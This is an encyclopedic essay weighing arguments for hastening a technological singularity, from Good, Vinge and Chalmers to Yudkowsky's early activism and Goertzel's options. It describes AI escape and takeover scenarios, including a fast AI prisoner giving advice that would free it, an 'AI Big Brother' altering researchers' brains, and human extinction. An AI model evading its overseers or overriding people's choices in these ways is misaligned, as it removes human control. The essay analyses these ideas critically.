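# Arguments for accelerating technology toward a technological singularity

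## What the singularity is and what its advocates want

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world faster and more deeply than people can foresee or direct. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about. Some of them, and some engineers and investors, want it to arrive sooner than it otherwise would, a goal usually called acceleration. They hope for cures for disease, an end to poverty and much longer lives, and they consider anything that delays these benefits harmful.

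Many other people expect the singularity but dread it, so a forecast that it is near does not settle whether anyone should hasten it. The word is also confusing because people use it to mean at least three different things.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), written after the mathematician died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. He gave the conversation one sentence in a long memoir. He did not record which of them used the word or what they thought would cause the break, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

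The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause of the singularity in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought that people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that they would not need to invent anything after it.

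Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to omit it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation of Good's passage just before this clause, as does organism.earth, a website that collects quotations from the paper. The technology site Gizmodo replaces the clause with an ellipsis. The omission matters because the case for building the machine quickly is much easier to make without the condition.

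Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its present name in a 1983 magazine article and its best-known description at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, but also that large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves to computers so closely that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

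He argued by analogy with evolution that progress would be fast. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and developments that people had expected to be a million years away might come within a century.

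The best-known date for the singularity is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted from exponential trends in computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a period of change so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. He expects AI to match people by 2029 but places the singularity some fifteen years later. According to AI Impacts, a research group that has summarised the book's argument, he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not expand our intelligence enough to count as the singularity. He reserves the term for the 2040s, when he expects the computing capacity that people produce in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He also expects people to connect their brains directly to AI by 2045, according to the publisher's text for one of his later books.

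It is unclear how far to trust such dates. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's window has about four years left. In 2010, Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, says that some independent estimates have been much lower.

### Three meanings of one word

In 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks a singularity is desirable and works to bring it about. Yudkowsky (2007) later complained that people were mashing three separate theses into "Singularity paste". He gave each thesis a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

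Kurzweil argues that change accelerates because technological progress speeds up further progress. Change is therefore faster now than it was five hundred years ago, and people who judge by their own past will underestimate what is coming. The strong form of his thesis holds that progress follows curves, typically exponential, that are smooth enough for forecasters to predict when inventions will arrive. The thesis doesn't require a special moment when progress suddenly speeds up, because an exponential curve grows by the same proportion every year, and the point where it seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the graph.

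Vinge's event horizon thesis holds that once minds smarter than ours drive events, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the thesis holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as capable as that mind, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Vinge did not keep to the strong form himself, since he offered several guesses about how superhuman minds would communicate and merge. Advocates of acceleration can hardly keep to it either, because it would leave them no way to know that life beyond the horizon will be better.

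Good's intelligence explosion is a proposed feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence further. In Yudkowsky's strong form, the loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process dies out if that average is below one. At 0.9, for example, a single improvement leads to nine more in total. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing until a physical limit stops them.

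People often confuse Good's mechanism with a claim about speed, which Chalmers treats separately. Suppose that human-level AI systems design computer chips, and that two years of their work doubles the speed of the chips they run on. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. That is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. Yudkowsky used a version of this argument in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, and later disowned it. Either speed or intelligence could explode without any gain in the other. Chalmers uses "singularity" only for Good's mechanism, whether or not anything grows toward infinity.

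The loop may also fail to produce runaway growth. In a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) half-seriously proposed a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three theses support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what the year 2099 will be like by extending Moore's Law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the event horizon thesis, and assuming that progress will continue at the pace human engineers set contradicts the intelligence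 explosion thesis.

How advocates would speed up the singularity depends on which meaning they use. They would need to raise the general rate of growth if it means accelerating change, but if it means Good's explosion, they would need to build only one machine, which would then set the pace of all later progress.

### Expecting, welcoming, hastening and clearing the way

A person can expect a singularity, welcome it, try to hasten it, or try to remove obstacles to it. These often go together, but a person can expect a singularity without doing any of the others.

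Writing in 1993, Vinge expected the singularity but did not much welcome it. He wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. He also thought it could fit many of our happiest dreams, but said he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He did not think anyone could stop it, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. A person can accept this reason to doubt that bans work and still wish that they did.

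By 2005 Vinge had become more hopeful. He saw many reasons for hope if the transition took years (a "soft takeoff"), but found optimism very difficult if it took less than a hundred hours and came without warning (a "hard takeoff"). He gave the transition a qualified welcome and did not call for speeding it up. He wanted people to use technology to strengthen their own minds so that they could keep up with events and help guide them thoughtfully.

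Good's paper opens with a plain call for haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Building the machine early would not necessarily require fewer rules, since a government could fund a single laboratory to do it under strict supervision.

Clearing obstacles is the attitude most visible in recent politics. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible growth of technology, combines this attitude with the other three. People can also hold it without the others. For example, an investor who finds all talk of a singularity silly may lobby against an AI licensing law because it would cost her money, and her lobbying may still bring the singularity nearer.

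In practice, people who want to accelerate AI have five main means at hand:

- research, which finds better methods of building AI systems;
- money, which pays for researchers and for larger experiments;
- computing power, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them;
- deregulation, which removes rules that developers must satisfy before they build or release a system;
- opposition to pauses, which keeps governments or companies from agreeing to stop for a time.

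How much each of these achieves depends on what is holding AI back. In 1993 Vinge based his forecast largely on steadily improving hardware, which would make computing power the best investment. In 2010 Chalmers thought software was the greater bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which would make research more important. He argues that, "absent defeaters", human-level AI will arrive, followed by AI beyond the best human level and then by superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. By defeaters he means disasters, a lack of will to go on, and active prevention. The last two items on the list are meant to overcome defeaters, and campaigns against regulation and pauses oppose active prevention.

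### The terms of risk and ethics

Whether any of this is wise depends on a few ideas that recur throughout the debate.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It differs from confining the system, which Vinge thought hopeless against a mind much faster than ours. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and would eventually think of helpful advice that, if followed, would also set the prisoner free. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the difficulty of choosing the right goals to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. Müller also notes that the worry depends on the assumption that great intelligence does not bring goodness with it, while philosophers in the Kantian tradition have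 thought that it does, at least to some degree.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Superintelligence could pose such a risk. Muehlhauser (2012) holds that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, but that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the danger that accumulates each year without superintelligence, from causes such as ageing, disease and war. If the background risk of some disaster is *b* a year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ, so a risk of one in a thousand a year grows to about 9.5 percent over a century. Transition risk does not grow in this way with waiting, and it may fall if people use the time to make the technology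 safer.

On the person-affecting view, we should judge an act by its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choice. If a ten-year delay would make the transition to superintelligence slightly safer, someone who takes the person-affecting view will give weight to the living people who would die during those years and whom superintelligence might have saved. Someone who takes the impersonal view may find even a small gain in safety worth the wait, because so many people could live afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaned toward the impersonal view in a Financial Times profile, which reported the idea that preventing future catastrophes would do far more good than curing cancer or ending extreme poverty today.

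### AI in late 2026

Several leaders of the top AI companies now talk about the singularity in the present tense. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", although he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". In October 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

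These men build and sell the systems they are describing, so their word alone is weak evidence. They may also mean different things by "singularity". Altman's smooth curve sounds like accelerating change, which Vinge would not have accepted as enough. He held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only a "glut of technical riches". Good's explosion requires AI systems to do the work of improving AI, and how far they have begun to do so is still disputed.

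## What would justify hastening it

The simplest argument for hastening a singularity has one premise, that life afterwards would be better than life now. On this view, promoting a singularity makes sense only if the premise is true, and if it is, each year of delay leaves people worse off than they could have been.

Whether the premise is true does not determine whether haste is right. Someone who wants to justify acceleration also has to know how likely a good outcome is, what would happen without a singularity, whether a later one would go better, and whose interests count.

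### Good outcomes and bad ones

Chalmers assumes that an intelligence explosion could end disease and poverty, but could also destroy all sentient life. Because nobody can simply choose the good outcome, comparing a singularity with the present requires a probability and a value for each possible outcome. The expected value is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that continuing as at present is worth 1 and human extinction is worth 0. If a singularity has a good outcome worth *V* with probability *p*, and otherwise a bad outcome worth *B*, its expected value is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*B*. This exceeds 1 when *p* is greater than (1 − *B*)/(*V* − *B*). If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one is extinction, the probability of the good outcome only has to be greater than one in ten.

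That threshold is suspiciously low. If the chance of a good outcome is 11 percent, the calculation favours a singularity that kills everyone 89 times out of 100. Many people would refuse this bet even if they agreed that the good outcome is worth 10, because they don't think a large gain in a few cases makes up for losing everything in most of them. Expected value lets the gain offset the loss, and an advocate who relies on it has to defend that.

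Extinction may not be the worst outcome. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his symposium paper, Vinge suggested that a posthuman world might use minds equivalent to ours as components of larger ones. Some might only process signals, while others might be very humanlike but have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. If the bad outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, the chance of success required to justify hastening the singularity rises from 10 percent to 55 percent.

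A singularity may also never happen. Chalmers sorts the obstacles to one into three kinds. Structural obstacles stop intelligence from amplifying itself. For example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, leaving intelligence only about 21 percent above where it started. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that explodes does not bring other important abilities with it. Manifestation obstacles, his defeaters, keep people or machines from using abilities they have. Chalmers considers these the most serious obstacles to a singularity.

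The correlation obstacles matter more to whether a singularity would be good. An explosion in programming ability might produce much better science without producing more wisdom or happiness. Chalmers admits that skill at design is not especially likely to correlate with happiness, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that it correlates with the ability to create happy systems. That ability would not in itself make people already alive any happier, and, as Chalmers notes, the designers would still have to choose to use it.

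### What would happen otherwise

The gamble of hastening a singularity should be compared with the futures likely without one, rather than with life today, because the world will change either way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this comparison in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). "Transcension" is his word for a fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, at any speed. If our choices cannot affect what the world is like after a Transcension, he wrote, the only ethical question is whether that world would be better than the states likely to exist without one. If our choices can affect it, we also have to decide which kinds of Transcension to seek and which to avoid.

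In an invented example, life today is worth 1 and life after a singularity would be worth 0.9, perhaps because people would be healthier but would have lost much that they cared about. Without a singularity, wars and engineered diseases would soon reduce the value of life to 0.5. The premise that life after a singularity would be better than life today fails, because 0.9 is less than 1. Hastening the singularity is still right, because the value of life will not stay at 1 either way, and 0.9 is better than 0.5.

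The word "soon" matters in this example. If the fall to 0.5 were two centuries away, it would give people a reason to want a singularity within two centuries, which is a much weaker demand than that it come as early as possible.

David Brin, a science-fiction writer, made an argument of this kind in the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He believed that a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The means of mass destruction were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, and he thought everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. An outcome can be awful and still happen, so this is a poor reason to expect a singularity, but it could be a good reason to want one if the singularity would bring sanity and wisdom as well as more powerful tools. A singularity that spread new weapons faster than wisdom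 would increase the danger Brin described.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The baseline can also count against acceleration. If ordinary medicine and economic growth would raise the value of life to 3, a singularity worth 2 would be better than today but worse than having no singularity. Vinge wrote that if machines never "wake up" and there is no singularity, progress in hardware would level off, and people would probably see the result as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress. Someone who accepts that forecast would have to expect a much better singularity to justify the risk than someone who accepts Brin's.

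### Now or later

Justifying hastening a singularity requires showing that it would be better now than a few years later, not only that it would be better than every future without one. Much of the practical disagreement is about this timing, because few people who want to slow AI down want to do without superintelligence forever.

In a second invented example, a good outcome is worth 10 times the continuing present, a failure is worth nothing, and the chance of success today is 0.8. The expected value of going ahead is 10 × 0.8 = 8. Waiting would reduce the value of a good outcome by 5 percent but raise the chance of success to 0.9, which gives 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55. The premise holds by a wide margin, since 8 is far more than the present's value of 1, but haste is still wrong because waiting has a higher expected value.

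The result is sensitive to the numbers. Suppose waiting loses a share *c* of the value, and the chance of success is *p* now and *q* later. Waiting is better when (1 − *c*)*q* is greater than *p*. If waiting loses 5 percent of the value and *p* is 0.8, *q* has to exceed about 0.842. If *q* were only 0.83, the expected value of waiting would fall to about 7.9, and haste would be the better choice.

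The same formula limits how long a delay can be justified, and the limit is shorter when the present chance of success is higher. The later chance cannot exceed 1, so if the present chance is 0.8, no delay is worth losing more than 20 percent of the value.

Two people can accept this formula and disagree completely about what to do. Someone who takes the person-affecting view will usually see more harm in delay than someone who takes the impersonal view. They may also disagree about whether waiting improves the chance of success. If nobody does useful safety work during a delay, the delay does harm and has no benefit.

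Several writers have therefore looked for ways to use the time. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) closes with recommendations for making a controlled explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. Chalmers suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first greater-than-human systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He calls this very far from foolproof but thinks it might improve the odds.

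Goertzel later proposed an "AI Nanny", a greater-than-human system that would monitor and prevent further attempts to build such systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, somebody would probably have built an ordinary system one level above it, making the nanny obsolete. Chalmers thought an enormous, coordinated worldwide project might avoid this problem, but he doubted such coordination was feasible. A single breakaway project could also leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

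His objection concerns the "later" option, which in the invented example means that everyone waits and then tries again with better odds. If some developers wait while less careful ones continue, the chance of success may fall from 0.8 instead of rising to 0.9. The case for delay therefore depends on whether people can bring about the kind of delay it assumes.

### Better by what standard, and for whom

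All the figures so far depend on expressing the value of a world as a single number. Chalmers declined to supply one or to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, because we don't know what the world after it would be like, and even if we did, its value would be hard to assess.

Chalmers distinguishes two senses in which a world can be better. Agent-relative value is how good the world would be for ourselves and the people we care about, and agent-neutral value is how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a world exists. Replacing humanity with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but he sees a case that it would be good from the neutral standpoint if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

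He also finds less dramatic cases hard. Many people, but not all, would welcome immortality, and some would regret the rapid loss of human traditions. Living through an intelligence explosion might itself be unpleasant, because of constant competition and instability, or because certain kinds of intellectual work would come to seem pointless. He adds that superintelligent systems that shared our values could presumably arrange things to suit those values. That reassurance depends mostly on whether the systems would share them.

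Goertzel tried to state a standard, starting with maximising happiness, but worried that this would favour a universe consisting of a single wave of ecstasy with no minds or lives left in it. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He conceded that a universe governed by these two principles would probably not preserve humans, since we are far from maximally happy. His preferred version adds choice, so that beings may decline to be improved. But it allows one being's choice to override another's when the result is more happiness and growth, so other beings could still override humanity's refusal.

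Goertzel also held that reason alone cannot choose among such standards, though it can show whether a policy serves one that someone has already accepted. If he is right, two people could agree on every forecast about superintelligence and still disagree about whether to hasten it.

The choice of beneficiaries matters just as much. A world worth 10 on average might be worth 20 to half the population and nothing to the other half. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper but says he will not argue that it is correct. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even greater risks. The developers who decide when to go ahead may therefore accept odds that are bad for everyone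 else.

A reader commenting on Mike Treder's *Singing the Singularity* (2009), an essay critical of singularity enthusiasts, would press a button to start a singularity even if it were 75 percent likely to kill everyone. The reader argued that life is unacceptably bad for too many people and that the world has very little to lose. If extinction is valued at 0, a 25 percent chance of survival is worth taking only if the survivors' world would be more than four times as good as the present. Someone whose present life is worth only 0.2 would therefore need an outcome worth just over 0.8. This reasoning makes sense for a desperate person deciding only for themselves, but pressing the button would also risk killing everyone who thinks life is worth keeping.

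### If nobody can see past it

The argument so far has assumed that people can estimate, at least roughly, how good a world run by superintelligence would be, but they may not be able to. If the strong form of the event horizon thesis is true, nobody can know that life after a singularity would be better, and the case for hastening one has no foundation.

Much of the support for this objection comes from Vinge. He wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also thought that the posthuman era might not fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume isolated minds that communicate slowly, and superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves. If he was right, we may not be able to call that era better than the present.

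Treder thought it imprudent of advocates to call a singularity unquestionably a good thing when they admitted that they were very uncertain about what it would be like. One reader replied that, among people who held the Singularity Institute in high regard, he knew of "not a single person" who assumed that a singularity would necessarily be good. That is a fair defence of those people, but it doesn't answer the objection. Someone who works to bring about a singularity must at least think it more promising than the alternative, and total ignorance gives no reason to think so.

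In his 1998 comment, Bostrom pointed out that if we can know nothing about the world after a singularity, we have no reason to try to steer toward a desirable one, because we cannot anticipate what any present action will lead to. By the same logic, nobody could have a reason to fear that world, so total ignorance would also weaken the case against acceleration. It would still favor opponents, because acceleration takes money and effort, and people who know nothing about the outcome have no reason to spend either to reach it sooner.

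Advocates can reply that judging a decision by its expected value requires only some idea of the odds, as when a doctor recommends an operation without knowing how it will turn out. But the doctor gets her odds from earlier operations, and nobody has been through a singularity. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and that the chance of success is known only to lie between 5 and 95 percent. The expected value then lies between 0.5 and 9.5, a range that runs from a very bad bet to a very good one. Assuming a chance of one half gives 5, which seems to favour going ahead, or 0 if the bad outcome is worth −10, but both results depend on that assumption.

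The reply is stronger if we can foresee part of the future, and there are good reasons to think we can. Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison between people trying to understand posthumans and goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and sciences of the mind. He saw little reason to think that nobody could explain new concepts of mind to us. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as it usually does.

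Bostrom suggested that people might still be able to predict the outline of a world after the singularity. Superintelligent minds would have great power to make the world conform to their values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what it would become. He expected the values to be those of the creators unless the creators made a serious mistake. This helps the expected-value reply, but it makes the odds of a good outcome depend largely on whether developers can give a machine the values they intend. Advocates would therefore strengthen their case more by showing that alignment works than by forecasting cures and wealth.

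Another answer to the objection is that unpredictable change is normal and has usually turned out well. The people who first farmed or built factories could not foresee the results either, and most of us are glad they went ahead. Brin cited evidence that the education and good sense of Western civilisation had never been higher.

The record of past technologies is mixed, however. Treder observed that nearly every significant technology has brought both opportunities and threats, and that people have used fire to kill millions as well as for countless good purposes. The larger problem is that advocates describe the singularity as unlike anything before it, and the more different it is, the less we can learn about it from the record. People also guided earlier changes and had time to correct many of their mistakes, while an intelligence explosion might leave machines to guide what happens.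 The record would also exclude any civilisation that destroyed itself completely, since none of its members would survive to report it.

The closest precedent for the singularity is probably the rise of humans, which Vinge used as his analogy. Humans, as the more intelligent species, did very well from it. Vinge asked readers to think of the different ways we relate to animals, and some of those ways should worry anyone who expects to be in the animals' position.

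The remaining justification is **trust in greater intelligence**, the idea that minds far wiser than ours would know what is best even if we don't. Chalmers traces the dispute over this idea to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a mind of any intelligence could want anything. Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion should also bring a "morality explosion".

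Both steps, from intelligence to rationality and from rationality to morality, have gaps. An intelligent system may not be rational, and Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a machine that is very good at engineering might lack. Chalmers leans toward Hume, though he says he cannot be certain. Bostrom sided with Hume more bluntly in a 1998 comment. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

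A machine could cause disaster without malice. Chalmers argues that if a system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Even a perfectly moral machine might disappoint us, because what is right from a neutral standpoint might not be good for humans.

If machines became benign simply by becoming intelligent, that would be an unusually strong argument for haste. Waiting is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of success, and there would be little to improve. But if Hume was right that reason alone does not determine values, a machine's values depend on how people build it, and a few more years of learning how to do that could be worth a great deal.

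## The first singularity activists

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky campaigned for people to build a superintelligence as fast as they could, because he believed that greater intelligence brings goodness with it. He later gave up this belief, and by 2025 he wanted a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. He wrote down his reasons at each stage, so it is unusually easy to see which of his arguments for haste depended on that belief.

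### From belief to activism

The campaign grew out of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts who discussed life extension and machine intelligence on an internet mailing list in the 1990s. Their leading thinker was the philosopher Max More, who later proposed a "proactionary principle" in response to precautionary limits on technology. The Extropians were strongly individualist and distrusted authority, especially government.

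LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, credits the word "Singularitarian" to the Extropian Mark Plus, who is usually said to have coined it in 1991. At first it meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) changed it to mean someone who acts to bring one about. He counted helping when a chance comes up as 25 percent commitment, looking for chances as 50 percent, and planning and creating them as 80 percent.

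Yudkowsky added two conditions to keep the word "Singularitarian" from being hijacked. First, a Singularitarian has to pursue the singularity through technology, not mystical means. "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", he wrote, and if you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic. Second, a Singularitarian has to be willing to share whatever fate she expects for most of humanity. He compared this to the word "libertarian", which doesn't describe someone who wants liberty only for himself. A woman who hopes to be the first person to copy her mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind is trying to cause a singularity, but she is not a Singularitarian.

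### The case for haste

Yudkowsky published the *Principles* when he was twenty and revised them in April 2001. He started from the fact that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year. He wanted to permanently end death, along with poverty, cruelty and every other evil he could name, but he added that this could never be a promise.

The death toll explains why someone might want a singularity, but it doesn't show that a fast one would be safe. Yudkowsky argued that waiting was dangerous too. He thought that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would create a greater-than-human mind whatever safeguards were in place. In the meantime, humanity could destroy itself, most likely in a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. In his view, someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people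 could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because an intelligence can have a conscience and need not be blindly destructive.

The argument depends on the superintelligence having a conscience and being powerful enough to stop anyone from building the weapon afterwards. Without a conscience, it may be a superweapon itself, and then it no longer matters which comes first. Yudkowsky also admitted to a puzzle. If intelligent species usually survive by creating superintelligence, some should have spread across the universe by now, yet the skies look empty. He could not think of any fate for an intelligent species, good or bad, that fitted this.

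Yudkowsky then argued against waiting for a later generation, because waiting would not change humanity's fundamental options and would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. But a later generation could have a better chance of success with the same options, and he gave no reason to think that the chance would stay the same.

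He did give a reason to think it might get worse. He argued that any significant delay would require coercion, which would drive the key technologies into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists. This is a serious objection to a ban that only some countries enforce, but a weaker one to a delay that the leading developers accept voluntarily.

The *Principles* include a rule against suppressing any technology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a short, planetwide war, but he opposed banning or regulating it, partly because of the secrecy argument again. He favoured stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought refusing to develop them would have been suicidal, since Hitler or Stalin might have got them first.

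He also saw a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two sides both lose by pursuing their own advantage. For every enthusiast who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who felt the reverse. If each tried to suppress the other's technology, they would both lose to less far-sighted people. AI might also need nanotechnology for its hardware. Yudkowsky compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out the tires. He also thought that fear of technology spreads, so anyone who campaigned for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would end up with a Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill that covered AI too.

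The warning that regulation will spread can only persuade people who already want AI left unregulated, since someone who fears both technologies would welcome the broader bill. The truce between enthusiasts is also a bad idea if one of them is right that the other's technology will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky went further, arguing that even if we knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found this "Shiva-Singularity" far less attractive than a singularity that people survived, but thought it might be the best option available. His position comes close to what is now called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

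Most people would want another option: to live an ordinary life and leave behind children who can do the same. Yudkowsky had ruled this out in the long run because he thought humanity could not go on forever with minds like ours. Even if he was right, humanity might still last a very long time that way. The argument also assumes that whatever replaces us would be better than we are, which is much easier to believe if intelligence brings goodness.

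### A plan with a deadline

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a detailed programme to the Extropians' mailing list in a message headed *SITE* (2000). The programme's target date was 2010 if work began soon.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed starting Good's intelligence explosion on purpose, with a self-improving "seed AI" that would at first be less intelligent than a person. The plan would succeed if at least one greater-than-human mind existed with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky's date of 2010 was his estimated deadline for succeeding before nanotechnology arrived, not a forecast, and he would have preferred 2005.

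He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write with a realistic budget. He therefore planned for volunteers to develop the core of the system as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, as they had done with the Linux operating system. The system would be useful as a programmer's assistant, first by finding bugs and later by giving programming languages some common sense. Companies would then have a commercial reason to improve it, and the work would grow as explosively as the World Wide Web had. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final stage. It would begin with one or two full-time developers, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money.

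Yudkowsky expected opposition and wanted his allies to resist attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if resistance failed. He noted that the project might have to move to Australia or China. He described the easiest path to a singularity as one where politicians did not interfere and supercomputer vendors either believed in the project or ignored what it was doing. He doubted that such a quiet path was possible, but his readiness to accept a good deal of secrecy without coercion fits awkwardly with his complaint that coercion would push research into secrecy.

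Much of the plan soon became obsolete. After Yudkowsky and his allies founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he decided that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI, and he dropped the open-source approach. The deadlines passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war. In the hostile Truthdig essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Émile Torres lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including that his team would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010.

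These failures count against the argument as well as its author, because the urgency came largely from the race with nanotechnology. If everyone had stopped working on AI from 2000 to 2010, nobody would have built a nanotechnological superweapon first. The pause would have led to more deaths only if somebody could have built a benevolent superintelligence during those years, and nothing suggests that anyone could have.

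### Goertzel's two options

Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI system, took a more cautious position in his 2004 essay. He shared Yudkowsky's fear that advanced nanotechnology or genetic engineering would eventually make it easy for one person to destroy everyone. He also agreed that renouncing technology was hopeless, because few people would give up its benefits. But he didn't think this was enough to justify launching a superintelligence.

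Goertzel saw two strong options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The AI Buddha would improve itself without limit, guided by his principles of happiness, growth and choice. AI Big Brother, an early version of his AI Nanny, would aim for stability, and in extreme cases might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. He disliked this option, but he respected its consistency and thought it might prove the better one.

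Goertzel wanted experiments to decide how fast to build AGI. Researchers would quickly build AI systems that were below human level but could partly rewrite themselves, and would watch what happened to the systems' goals. If the systems tended to become power-hungry, people should build Big Brother and go slowly. If the dangers seemed acceptable compared with the alternatives, people should create AGI as fast as possible. He wanted this research done quickly but left open whether to rush the launch of AGI.

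Goertzel wanted researchers to present their findings to the public before anyone made the decision. He doubted that anyone could guarantee that people who wanted to keep living as they do now could do so. Developers would therefore have to lie about the guarantee, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or launch against most people's will. Goertzel chose persuasion because he valued people's freedom to choose.

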